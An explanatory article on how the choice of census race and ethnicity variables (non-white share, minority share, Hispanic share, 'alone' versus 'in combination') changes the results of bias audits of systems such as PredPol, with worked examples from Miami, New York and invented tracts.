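# Choosing race and ethnicity variables to test for bias in different cities

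## Why does a test for racial bias need a choice of category?

Police departments, lenders, insurers and tax assessors in the United States use software to help decide where officers patrol, who gets a loan, what a policy costs and how much a home is worth. These decisions can harm some racial or ethnic groups more than others, so regulators, journalists and sometimes the companies themselves test the software for bias. The tests compare groups, so evaluators must first decide which groups to compare and how to count their members. The measure of race or ethnicity they choose is called the race variable. When the software makes decisions about places, this is usually a census figure, such as the share of a neighbourhood's residents who are Hispanic, Black or non-white. These figures often rank a city's neighbourhoods differently, so a system can look biased on one figure but not on another.

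PredPol, for example, is a crime-forecasting program that UCLA professors adapted from a method for predicting earthquake aftershocks. It used a police department's past crime reports to mark 500-by-500-foot squares for officers to patrol on a given shift. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), the company behind it sent more than 5.9 million of these forecasts between 2018 and 2021, and more than one in 33 US residents were potentially subject to patrol decisions that drew on them. The software used no data on race, and the company said this removed any possibility of civil rights violations.

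To check, The Markup (2021), a news outlet that covers technology, worked with the website Gizmodo to match the forecasts for 38 cities and counties to census figures for block groups, which are clusters of blocks with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. They compared the racial and ethnic makeup of the most heavily targeted block groups in each jurisdiction with that of the jurisdiction as a whole. Black or Hispanic residents made up a larger share of the targeted block groups in at least 32 of the 38 places. The same was true of Black residents considered alone in 25 places, Hispanic residents considered alone in 21, Asian residents in 13 and white residents in 8.

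So an evaluator who looked only at Black residents would have found no excess in 13 places, and one who looked only at Hispanic residents would have found none in 17. The direction of the disparity can also differ between groups within one city. In The Markup's *Fresno, Calif*, a data sheet on one of the 38 places, the most-targeted areas had larger Black and Hispanic shares than the city overall but a smaller Asian share. To answer "Is PredPol racially biased?", an evaluator therefore first has to specify a group and a comparison, as in "Did its forecasts in Fresno fall mostly on areas with a larger Hispanic share than the city as a whole?" The answer would show only whether a disparity exists. The company's chief executive told The Markup that some areas received more patrol boxes because their residents reported more crime, and naming the groups doesn't settle whether that is a good defence.

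### Tests on people and tests on places

Some datasets record a race or ethnicity for each person. The best-known example in research on algorithmic fairness comes from COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on the risk that they will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica compared the scores of Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, using the race recorded by the sheriff. Somebody had already chosen those categories. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) regard race as a social construct, not a fixed attribute of individuals. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, they point out that the county listed "Hispanic" as a race, whereas the census treated it as an ethnicity. One of the ProPublica reporters told them that he did not know how the county had classified people.

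Often nobody has recorded people's race or ethnicity. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Twitter's ranking of posts gave users of some races more visibility than others. Twitter did not ordinarily collect users' race, so the team assigned each user to a county and compared the county's Black and white shares with its share of "amplified" users, meaning those whose posts drew more views than the median US user's after an adjustment for followers and number of posts. The test therefore compared counties and did not assign a race to any individual.

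A test that compares neighbourhoods measures a different kind of bias from one that compares individual people. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines whether a new machine-learning model made property tax assessments fairer in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and has both kinds of measure for the same home sales. The neighbourhood measure is a minority share based on census figures for Black and Hispanic residents, and the individual measure is the owner's likely race, inferred from the seller's surname. The correlation between the two was only 0.34, where 1 would mean that they moved together exactly. The racial gap in Chicago narrowed on both measures after the new model was introduced, though the surname-based estimate was less precise. Liu prefers the neighbourhood measure, arguing that a largely automated assessment leaves staff little room to treat individual owners differently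 but can easily carry over the effects of past segregation. An evaluator who suspected staff of favouring certain owners would need the individual measure.

### What an area's figures cannot show about its residents

Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 residents, 60 of them Hispanic, and police stop 30 residents. Those 30 could all be Hispanic, which would be half of the Hispanic residents, or they could all be non-Hispanic, which would be three-quarters of the rest. The neighbourhood's totals are the same either way. The sociologist W. S. Robinson set out this point mathematically in 1950, using two-by-two tables of the kind that *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* describes. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for treating a pattern among areas as a pattern among individuals.

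The error can reverse the direction of a relationship as well as distort its size. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts Robinson's example, in which US states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy rates, although individual records showed that foreign-born people were less likely to be literate. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Belli and colleagues concede that their audit has the same weakness, because a county with a large Black population might have many amplified users and, in principle, none of them might be Black.

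In the Northridge neighbourhood of Los Angeles, for example, The Markup found a majority-white block group where every PredPol forecast fell on blocks whose residents were almost all Hispanic. Counted by block group, those forecasts appeared to target a white area. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts fell on car parks and sports fields in richer, whiter districts, and the analysis counted them towards the people who lived nearby, although the forecasts had nothing to do with those people's homes. Analysing smaller areas helps with the problem in Northridge, but not with the car parks and sports fields in Farmers Branch.

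Tests on places are still useful. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises health researchers for assuming that findings about individuals are always closer to the truth than findings about areas. A patrol goes to a place, and everyone who lives there is exposed to it whatever their race. Area figures therefore show directly whether Hispanic neighbourhoods receive more patrols, but not whom the officers stop when they get there.

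### Three ways to measure a disparity

An evaluator can use a race variable in several ways, but three measures cover most of the tests relevant here. An invented town illustrates them. It has five neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each, and police make 100 patrols a week. To keep the arithmetic simple, every resident belongs to exactly one of three groups.

| Neighbourhood | Hispanic | Black | White, not Hispanic | Patrols per week |
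|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 60% | 5 |
| B | 20% | 5% | 75% | 10 |
| C | 30% | 20% | 50% | 15 |
| D | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20 |
| E | 50% | 15% | 35% | 50 |

Under demographic parity, groups receive an outcome at equal rates, or in proportion to their numbers. If we divide each neighbourhood's patrols among groups according to their share of its residents, Hispanic residents receive 40% of the patrols but are 30% of the town, while Black residents receive 14.5% and are 16% of the town. The plan clearly fails the standard for Hispanic residents and nearly meets it for Black residents. The Markup cites a similar calculation for a real city, from a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders. The study estimated that the software would have given Hispanic residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a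 half times as much.

A difference in error rates takes account of whether decisions were correct, which demographic parity does not. Imagine that a program flags 30 defendants out of 100 in each of two groups, so that parity holds. In the first group, 80 people never reoffend and the program wrongly flags 20 of them, an error rate of 25%. In the second, 50 never reoffend and it wrongly flags 5, or 10%. The error rates differ by 15 percentage points despite the parity. Tests on places can also use errors. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) cites work by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, which found that automated valuations undervalued homes in Black-majority neighbourhoods relative to comparable homes in white-majority ones. To measure errors, however, the evaluator must know the right answer. A home eventually has a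 sale price, but The Markup could not establish whether the crimes that PredPol forecast had taken place.

The remaining measure is the correlation between a group's share of an area's population and the score or number of patrols the area receives. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship of the kind being measured. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points on a graph lie along a straight line. Spearman correlation first replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only whether areas with a higher share tend to have higher scores, regardless of how much higher. In the invented town, Hispanic share and patrols put the five neighbourhoods in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.89, because neighbourhood E has far more patrols than a straight line would predict. For Black share, the Spearman correlation is −0.3 and the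 Pearson correlation is −0.22. Spearman is safer when a few areas have extreme scores, which is common in patrol data.

The Markup measured how the number of forecasts correlated with each group's share of residents in 38 jurisdictions. The median Spearman correlations were 0.16 for Black share, 0.14 for Hispanic share, −0.07 for Asian share and −0.26 for white share. These are all fairly weak, and the correlations vary widely between places. The strongest median is for white share, which an evaluator worried about bias against minorities might not think to measure.

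A correlation can also miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. When Chicago changed its assessment model, Liu found that errors fell by 40% in the third of census tracts (small statistical areas) with the lowest minority shares and by 32% in the third with the highest, but by only 16% in the middle third. A single correlation coefficient could be close to zero despite those differences. A correlation doesn't explain why two things are related, either. *B-Fair* (2026) compares car insurance liability premiums with minority share in Chicago and finds that premiums are highest in the ZIP codes where minority share is highest, but that is before any adjustment for risk.

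The same arithmetic applies to a system's inputs. An input that does not name race but correlates with it, such as median rent, is a proxy, so leaving race out of the data guarantees very little. Location is a common proxy, though not always an improper one. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, accept that flood insurance should cost more where it floods, but object when a person's credit score drops merely because they live in a poor neighbourhood. Whether an input counts as a proxy also depends on the race variable. Rent might correlate closely with the Hispanic share of residents in one city and the Black share in another, so an evaluator who checked only one of the two would miss the proxy in one of the cities.

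### Three choices inside one variable

A phrase like "correlation with percent Black" looks like a technical detail. It contains three separate decisions.

One choice is which group to measure. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots to recommend ZIP codes to home buyers in four cities, and stated the buyer's race or ethnicity in some of the requests. In one set of Houston tests, where the chatbot first had to infer the buyer's priorities, they found no significant steering of Black or Hispanic buyers towards areas with more residents of their own group. The same recommendations showed significant steering of those buyers towards white-majority areas when measured by white share. In their Twitter audit, Belli and colleagues report a small negative association between white share and visibility and no significant one for Black share,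 although their published confidence intervals for Black share exclude zero. A lower white share does not always mean a higher Black share, because people from other groups live in these places too.

An evaluator also has to choose a comparison group. In the invented town, Black residents receive about 18 patrols per 1,000 people, white residents about 17, and all non-Black residents together about 20. Black residents are therefore patrolled less than the rest of the town but more than its white residents, and the evaluator could truthfully publish either finding.

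The last choice is which official definition to use. The census data behind the Twitter audit list "White" and "White alone, not Hispanic or Latino" as separate variables, and a Hispanic person who reports only white counts in the first but not the second. The Markup left people who identify as multiracial out of its analysis. It also had trouble with the arrest statistics that police departments send to the FBI, because no department in its sample reported Hispanic arrests separately. Those arrests were counted in the white and Black totals, so the apparent white arrest rate included arrests of Hispanic people.

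The correct choices, if there are any, may differ between cities. In *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) worked with data from four cities and hold that the appropriate way to represent race "will differ between localities". This can be tested as the claim that no single race variable suits every city. Samad and colleagues lend it some support when they conclude from Houston's odd results that a city is "not a neutral testing unit". Jafta and colleagues support it less directly. They simulated cities in which they knew the decisions to be fair. With a pass mark borrowed from another population, their audit wrongly flagged up to 21% of the fair systems. With a pass mark set for each city, it flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%. However, their result concerns pass marks and doesn't show that the categories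 must change as well.

The claim could also mean either that each city needs its own variable, which someone with local knowledge must pick, or only that one variable is too few. If one is merely too few, evaluators could report the same set of several variables in every city, which would keep cities comparable. The difference matters because discretion is easy to abuse. Jafta and colleagues insist that regulators declare what a fair system may look like before anyone examines the outcomes, since a later choice could produce whatever verdict was wanted. An evaluator who picks a race variable city by city could likewise pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

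## Whom does each census variable count?

Most US tests of software that makes decisions about places use figures from the Census Bureau. The Bureau tries to count every resident once a decade, and it surveys a sample of households every year through the American Community Survey (ACS). Both ask about race and Hispanic origin in separate questions, so a Hispanic woman who ticks "White" and no other race counts toward her neighbourhood's minority share but not its non-white share. In a city with many Hispanic residents, an evaluator who treats the two shares as interchangeable can misclassify a large part of the population.

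### Two questions on one form

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories that federal agencies use for race and ethnicity. Under OMB's *1997 standards*, people who filled in a form themselves first answered an ethnicity question: whether they were Hispanic or Latino, meaning that they had roots in a Spanish-speaking country such as Spain, Mexico or Cuba. They then answered a separate question about race. Hispanic people could be of any race. People could choose several races but only one answer on ethnicity. OMB (2024) has since replaced these standards, but the 2020–2024 ACS figures still follow the two-question format.

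The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Standards for Maintaining, Collecting, and Presenting Federal Data on Race and Ethnicity* also permits a combined format, with Hispanic on the same list as the races, where self-reporting isn't feasible. An agency whose staff record race by looking at people may therefore have no figure for Hispanic people who are white, so an evaluator could not match its records to a census count of white residents.

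The race question has five required categories: white, Black, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Race*, OMB lets the Bureau offer "Some Other Race" as a sixth. The definitions are based on a person's origins and do not always match everyday usage. For instance, people of Lebanese, Egyptian or Iranian origin count as white. Many Hispanic respondents find none of the five named races fits. According to Census Reporter's *Race and Hispanic Origin*, a guide to the survey's tables, more than a quarter of Hispanic people choose only "Some Other Race," compared with a fraction of one percent of non-Hispanic people.

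Respondents can tick more than one race, so the Census Bureau counts each race in two ways. "Black alone" means people who reported only Black, and "Black alone or in combination" means everyone who reported Black, whatever else they reported. Someone who ticks both Black and white is counted under "two or more races" and in both in-combination totals, but not under "Black alone" or "white alone". The "alone" categories and "two or more races" therefore add up to the whole population, while the in-combination totals usually add up to more.

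"Black alone", like "white alone", includes Hispanic people who tick only that race. An evaluator who wants to exclude them needs "Black alone, not Hispanic or Latino".

### Which columns give which variable

Two ACS tables supply most race variables. The simpler one does not separate people by Hispanic origin. It gives the total population, the number of people who reported each of the six races alone, and the number who reported two or more (Census Reporter, *Table B02001*). The other lists the same races separately for non-Hispanic and Hispanic people (Census Reporter, *Table B03002*).

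Imagine a census tract of 1,000 people who gave these answers:

| Race reported | Not Hispanic | Hispanic | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White alone | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Black alone | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Asian alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Some other race alone | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Two or more races | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

B02001 contains only the figures under "Everyone". B03002 contains the two columns to the left of it. Data files usually number the lines of each table from the top, with the total population as line 1, so an evaluator can calculate the main variables as follows:

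| Variable | Table | People counted | Share of the tract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white share | B02001 | Total (line 1) minus white alone (line 2) | 55% |
| Minority share | B03002 | Total (line 1) minus non-Hispanic white alone (line 3) | 70% |
| Hispanic share | B03002 | Hispanic or Latino (line 12) | 55% |
| Black alone | B02001 | Black alone (line 3) | 12% |
| Non-Hispanic Black alone | B03002 | Non-Hispanic Black alone (line 4) | 10% |

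The non-white share and the Hispanic share are both 55% here, but only 400 of the 550 people counted in each are the same. The other 150 people in the Hispanic share are white alone, and the other 150 in the non-white share are Black and Asian people who are not Hispanic. An evaluator who saw only the percentages might think the variables were interchangeable.

The minority share is 15 percentage points higher than the non-white share. The difference always equals the share of residents who are Hispanic and white alone, since they are the only people whom one variable includes and the other leaves out. The non-white share therefore depends heavily on how Hispanic residents answer the race question. The tract's non-white share would have been 15% if all 550 of them had ticked only "White", and 70% if none had. The Hispanic share would have been 55% and the minority share 70% in either case.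 This is a serious weakness, because two tracts with identical proportions of Hispanic, Black and Asian residents can have very different non-white shares.

Neither table gives the number of people who are Black alone or in combination. In this tract, it could be anywhere from 120 to 300, depending on how many of the 180 people with two or more races reported Black. The ACS publishes that count in table B02009, which is one of six such tables, each covering one race. Census Reporter's guide tells readers not to add the six counts together, because the same person can be included in several of them.

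Other ACS tables, such as those on income and home values, also come in versions for particular groups. There are versions for white alone and non-Hispanic white alone, but the only version for Black residents is Black alone, which includes Hispanic residents. An evaluator who uses these tables to compare Black and Hispanic incomes therefore counts Black Hispanic residents in both groups.

### The same gap in Miami

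Miami shows how large these differences can be in a real city. In the 2020–2024 ACS it had 459,745 residents, and America by Numbers' *Miami, Florida* lists 71.5% of them as Hispanic, 23.1% as white alone and 12.6% as Black alone. Data USA's *Miami, FL*, drawing on the same release, has about 55,500 non-Hispanic white residents and 54,600 non-Hispanic Black residents. The variables work out like this:

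| Variable | Miami, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|
| Non-white share | 76.9% |
| Minority share | 87.9% |
| Hispanic share | 71.5% |
| Black alone | 12.6% |
| Non-Hispanic Black alone | 11.9% |

In Miami, the minority share exceeds the non-white share by 11 points, so roughly 50,000 people there are Hispanic and white alone. The definition matters much less for Black residents, for whom the two figures differ by less than a point.

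Most of Miami's Hispanic residents appear in the data as people of two races, so the gap between the city's minority and non-white shares is smaller than one might expect given how many Cuban Americans there think of themselves as white. Data USA puts 228,000 of the city's 329,000 Hispanic residents in a category for two races of which one is "other". In a national ACS profile of Cuban Americans for 2022, the U.S. Census Bureau put 63% under two races. The way the Bureau codes answers probably explains much of this. The form has space for people to write an origin next to the race they tick, and the Bureau codes both. The NYC Department of City Planning's *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population* (2023) lists Cuban among the write-in answers that count as some other race. Someone who ticks "White" and writes "Cuban" can therefore be counted as white and some other race instead of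 white alone.

Excluding people of two or more races from Miami's race-only table would leave out about half the city. The non-white share is also unstable over time. City Stats' *Demographics in Miami, FL* reports a white-alone share of 34.2% in the previous release, whose data went back to 2019, before the Bureau changed how it coded these answers. From that release to the next, the non-white share rose by 11 points, while the Hispanic share rose by only 0.3 points.

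Even the label "white alone" has more than one meaning in the Bureau's own figures. For Miami-Dade County, which contains the city, the 2020 census results appear in *Miami-Dade County 2020 Census Data*, from the Florida Legislature's Office of Economic and Demographic Research. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Miami-Dade County, Florida* has population estimates for July 2025. The two sources give very different answers on race:

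| Miami-Dade County | 2020 census | July 2025 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| White alone | 29.5% | 79.8% |
| Non-white share | 70.5% | 20.2% |
| Hispanic share | 68.7% | 70.6% |
| Non-Hispanic white alone | 13.4% | 14.0% |
| Minority share | 86.6% | 86.0% |

The county's apparent gain of a million white residents in five years comes from a difference in race categories. The population estimates have no category for some other race, so people who reported it must be counted under another race, evidently white in most cases. The Bureau's summary pages make it easy to mistake this difference for a real one, because they take race figures from the estimates for counties but from the ACS for cities. On those pages, the non-white share is about 77% in Miami and 20% in its county. The minority share hardly changes between sources, since it does not depend on which race Hispanic people report.

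### What "alone" did to New York's Black population

Between 2010 and 2020, the number of New Yorkers who were Black alone and not Hispanic fell by 84,400, or 4.5%. Some news reports suggested that Black residents were choosing to settle elsewhere. The city's planners did not dispute that many had left, but when they also counted everyone who had reported Black along with another race, the decline was only 9,300, or about 0.5%. Counting white residents the same way changed a decrease of 3,000 to an increase of 100,400.

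The recount mattered so much because the number of non-Hispanic New Yorkers who were Black in combination with another race had more than doubled, from 70,600 to 145,700. Part of the increase was a real change in how people identified. For example, the number who reported both Black and white rose from 22,900 to 46,800. But 45,000 of the increase came from people coded as Black and some other race. In 2020 the form gave Black and white respondents a space to write their origins for the first time, and the Bureau coded origins that did not fit its definition of the race as "some other race". A New Yorker who ticked "Black" and wrote "Guyanese" was counted as Black and some other race, because the Bureau does not treat Guyanese as belonging to any one race, while one who wrote "Trinidadian" was still counted as Black alone. The planners estimate that this coding could account for as much as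 half of the apparent decline.

The Black-alone count would thus have fallen in Guyanese neighbourhoods between 2010 and 2020, even if nobody had moved or changed their mind about their race. For a test of how police or lenders treat Black people, there is little reason to leave out somebody who ticked "Black" and then named a country, so the in-combination count seems the better choice.

Counting people in every racial group they report causes a problem in tests of demographic parity that divide an area's patrols among groups, because a person who is Black and white would be assigned a share of the patrols twice. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing everyone who reported being Black with everyone who did not.

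The planners' figures also leave out Black Hispanic New Yorkers, because the planners put all Hispanic people in a separate group. ACS table B02009 includes them, so two analysts could both report "Black alone or in combination" for New York and get different totals.

### How uncertain is a tract's share?

ACS figures are estimates from a sample, and in small areas the sample is tiny. A census tract usually has 1,200 to 8,000 people, according to the Federal Depository Library Program (FDLP, 2026). For areas with fewer than 20,000 people, the ACS publishes only estimates that pool five years of answers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *American Community Survey Multiyear Accuracy of the Data*, such an estimate describes the average over the whole period, not any one year. A figure for 2020–2024 could therefore miss much of a recent change in a neighbourhood's population.

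Suppose the imaginary tract above has 400 occupied homes and is in a large city. The Bureau samples an average of about 5% of addresses a year in tracts of that size, so it would select about 20 addresses a year, or 100 over five years. Not all of them would reply. The Bureau normally sends interviewers to between a third and a half of the ordinary addresses that haven't replied, but since 2020 it hasn't had the resources to visit that many.

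With each estimate the ACS publishes a margin of error at 90% confidence. If the Bureau could repeat the survey many times, about 90% of the ranges it produced would contain the figure that a full count would have given. The published margins are for numbers of people, so an evaluator who wants a share has to calculate its margin. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* (2019), a handbook, has the formulas. The one for a share is:

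margin of the share = √(a² − p² × b²) ÷ T

Here T is the tract's population, b is the margin of error for that population, a is the margin of error for the number of people in the group, and p is the group's share of the tract's population.

If the tract has 1,000 ± 120 residents and 550 ± 130 Hispanic residents, then a² is 16,900 and p² × b² is 0.3025 × 14,400, or 4,356. The difference is 12,544, whose square root is 112. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.112, so the Hispanic share is 55%, plus or minus 11.2 percentage points. It could easily be 45% or 65%. At the 95% confidence level that most academic papers use, the margin would be about 13.3 points.

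Suppose that a neighbouring tract is 45% Hispanic, with the same margin. The margin on the difference between the two tracts is √(11.2² + 11.2²), or 15.8 points. That is larger than the 10-point difference, so we can't say with 90% confidence which tract has the larger Hispanic share. A Spearman correlation would still rank one above the other. Random errors like these usually pull a correlation towards zero, and adding more tracts doesn't remove that effect. A weak correlation between Hispanic share and patrols might therefore mean that the relationship is weak, or only that the shares are poorly measured.

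Smaller groups have margins of error that are smaller in percentage points but larger relative to the group's size. To get the margin on a sum, an evaluator squares the margins of the parts, adds them and takes the square root. If the tract has an estimated 100 non-Hispanic Black residents, plus or minus 60, and 20 Hispanic Black residents, plus or minus 25, then it has 120 Black residents, plus or minus 65, a margin of more than half the estimate. Black alone and non-Hispanic Black alone differ in this tract only by the 20 Hispanic Black residents, an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 15-point gap between the minority share and the non-white share is much more reliable, provided that the estimate of 150 Hispanic white residents that accounts for it has a reasonable margin.

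The problem mostly disappears in larger areas. Data USA's *Miami-Dade County, FL* lists 381,000 Hispanic residents who are white alone, with a margin of about 9,000, so their share of the county's population is uncertain by only about 0.3 points. Evaluators can also reduce the margin by merging neighbouring tracts, as City Demographics' *Margin of Error* does for city districts. Merging two tracts like the imaginary one would cut the margin on the Hispanic share from 11.2 points to 7.9, if their errors were independent. But larger areas hide more of the differences inside them, such as the Hispanic blocks that The Markup found in a majority-white part of Northridge.

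The margin of error accounts for random sampling error, but not for the bias that arises if people who answer differ from people who don't. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the 2024 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2025), response rates have been lower in the 2020s than in the 2010s, which raises that risk, although the characteristics of respondents nationally did not differ much between 2023 and 2024. The 2020 data are a particular problem. The Bureau changed its weighting to correct for bias in that year's responses, and five-year estimates that include 2020 also have larger margins of error.

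### Noise added for privacy

The census taken every ten years has no sampling error, because it tries to reach everyone. But the Census Bureau alters the counts for small areas so that nobody can use them to identify individuals. For the 1990 to 2010 censuses, it swapped the records of similar households between blocks. For 2020 it introduced an algorithm called TopDown, which adds random positive or negative amounts to the counts and then adjusts them so that no count is negative and the counts for small areas add up to those for larger ones.

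Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, measured how much error the new privacy system causes. They could not see the confidential records, but the Bureau had run the 2010 census through the system and released both the noisy counts and the final adjusted counts. The random noise averages out to zero, so they could detect bias from the adjustment by looking for a consistent gap between the two sets of counts.

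They paid particular attention to racially mixed areas, because earlier versions of the algorithm had undercounted them. In the final version they found essentially no such bias in census tracts. Total population was still too low in block groups, voting districts, and towns and cities that were 30% to 70% non-white, but only by about one to three people on average. The median block group has 1,242 residents, so the error there is at most about 0.25%. This would make patrols per resident look slightly too high in mixed block groups, but by far too little to explain a disparity that an evaluator would report.

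Tract counts are more accurate than block group counts because TopDown takes noisy counts for tracts directly but pieces together the published block groups from fragments of other areas. The errors in block groups are also partly systematic. When Kenny and colleagues compared two runs of the algorithm, the errors in block groups' total populations had a correlation of 0.62, while the errors for tracts were almost uncorrelated. They also found larger errors for Hispanic residents than for most other groups. A Hispanic total adds up counts of people of every race, and each of those counts has its own noise.

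Counts for individual blocks are much less reliable. The typical error in a block's count for one race is about three people, and the median inhabited block has only 23 residents. If 12 of those residents are Hispanic, an error of three could make the block's Hispanic share appear as low as 39% or as high as 65%, even if the total population is exactly right. Kenny and colleagues found errors of a similar size under the old swapping method, so earlier censuses are no more reliable for individual blocks.

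For tracts, the privacy noise in the 2020 census is usually negligible compared with the ACS's sampling error, so the census is usually the better choice for testing decisions from 2021. For decisions from 2026, an evaluator has to choose between a precise count that is six years out of date and a more recent ACS estimate that could be wrong by ten percentage points.

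## What happens to the variables when the census changes its questions?

To tell whether a system has become fairer over ten years, an evaluator needs race variables that mean the same thing at the start and the end. Their meaning often changes because the Census Bureau changes its questions and how it codes the answers. These changes can raise a neighbourhood's recorded non-white share by ten percentage points or more, even if nobody moves in or out or changes how they identify.

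### Census categories since 1790

In the first census, in 1790, census-takers sorted people into free white males aged 16 and over, younger free white males, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. They judged by appearance, according to *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, and counted people of mixed white and other parentage as "other free persons". Later censuses added and dropped categories, including a "Mexican" race that appeared only in 1930. Most residents could not choose their own race until the Census Bureau began mailing forms in the 1960s and 1970s. The Bureau first asked everyone about Hispanic origin in 1980.

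The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first set common categories for federal agencies in 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) explains that the directive listed four races and told agencies to put a person of mixed background in the category that best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 revision separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and made self-identification the preferred method. It also let people choose more than one race, which the census first allowed in 2000. Someone with a Black parent and a white parent might have ticked "Black" in 1990 and both "Black" and "white" in 2000, and so would be missing from the 2000 "Black alone" count even though their identity had not changed.

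### Why the multiracial population tripled in 2020

The 2020 census kept separate questions on Hispanic origin and race, but the Bureau added write-in lines for white and Black respondents and changed how it processed the answers. It recorded up to 200 characters of each written answer, compared with 30 in 2010, and coded up to six origins from it instead of two. Someone who had counted as white alone in 2010 could now count as white and some other race by writing "Cuban".

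Nationally, the number of people with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9% of the population to 10.2%, according to Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*. Much of the increase was among Hispanic people. The Census Bureau's published counts show how their recorded races changed, and what happened to the race variables for the country as a whole:

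| | 2010 census | 2020 census |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic people who are white alone | 53% | 20% |
| Hispanic people who are some other race alone | 37% | 42% |
| Hispanic people of two or more races | 6% | 33% |
| Non-white share of the US population | 27.6% | 38.4% |
| Minority share of the US population | 36.3% | 42.2% |
| Hispanic share of the US population | 16.3% | 18.7% |

The number of Hispanic people recorded as white alone fell from 26.7 million to 12.6 million, although the Hispanic population grew by nearly 12 million. If 53% of Hispanic people had still been recorded as white alone in 2020, the country's non-white share would have been about 32%. The change in their recorded race therefore accounts for more than half of the 11-point rise in that share. The minority share is less affected, but it can still change because a non-Hispanic person who ticked "White" and wrote an origin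 that the Bureau codes under another race also dropped out of "white alone".

Researchers disagree about how much of the multiracial increase was real. Contreras reports that the Bureau attributes a substantial share of it to better question design, coding and processing, and some to demographic change. In *The Multiracial Complication* (2024), the sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao called the boom largely a statistical illusion and argued that the Bureau had confused ancestry with identity and treated national origins as races. Both sides accept that the new procedures mattered, but they disagree about whether someone who ticks "White" and writes "Cuban" has reported a second race that the 2010 form missed or has only named a country.

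The Miami figures suggest that the procedures caused most of the change there. The city's white-alone share was 34.2% in the 2019–2023 ACS and 23.1% in the 2020–2024 ACS, and the two releases share four of their five years. If the share was close to 23% in each of those four years, it must have been about 79% in 2019 to give the older average, and no city's population changes that much in a year. A real change is more plausible in New York, where the number of people who reported both Black and white also doubled.

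Miami's 34.2% averages one year of the old coding with four of the new, so it doesn't describe the city in any single year. The 2020–2024 release is the first five-year release to use the new coding throughout, so an evaluator can't safely compare its non-white shares with those in any earlier one.

### One question instead of two

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised SPD 15, its standard for race and ethnicity data. OMB (2024) was concerned that many Hispanic people could not find a listed race that described them. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic either gave no race or were classified as "some other race" alone.

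The new standard replaces the two questions with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and puts "Hispanic or Latino" on the same list as "White" and "Black". People can tick as many boxes as they like, and "Hispanic or Latino" alone counts as a complete answer. The Bureau tested this format in 2015 on a sample of 1.2 million homes. The share of people choosing "some other race" fell to about 1%, according to the Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force (2026), a group of census data specialists.

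On a combined race and ethnicity form, "white alone" would mean people who ticked only "White", so it would no longer include anyone who also ticked "Hispanic or Latino". The non-white share would then equal the minority share, which would end the confusion between them. But a city with many white Hispanic residents would appear to have become much less white.

The revision also creates a "Middle Eastern or North African" category for people whom the 1997 standards count as white. According to the Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force, 79% of people with origins in the region ticked the new box when offered it in the 2015 test, and the share reporting only "White" fell from 85.5% to 20%. Most Armenian, Somali and Sudanese respondents did not tick the box, so the category will leave out some people whom an evaluator might expect it to include.

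To see the combined effect, take the imaginary tract of 1,000 people in which 550 are Hispanic. Suppose that 130 of the 180 residents with two or more races ticked only "White" and wrote in an origin such as "Cuban", so that the older coding would have counted them as white alone. Suppose also that all 550 Hispanic residents would tick "Hispanic or Latino" on a combined form, and that 30 of the 300 non-Hispanic white residents would tick only the new Middle Eastern box. The same people then produce these figures:

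| Variable | Two questions, 2010 coding | Two questions, 2020 coding | Combined question | Combined question with Middle Eastern box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white share | 42% | 55% | 70% | 73% |
| Minority share | 70% | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| Hispanic share | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Black alone | 12% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

The non-white share rises by 31 points and the Hispanic share doesn't change. The Hispanic share stays the same only if it includes everyone who ticks "Hispanic or Latino", whatever else they tick. If 110 of the 550 people who ticked it also ticked "White" or "Black", and a table listed them separately as multiracial, the Hispanic share would appear to be 44%.

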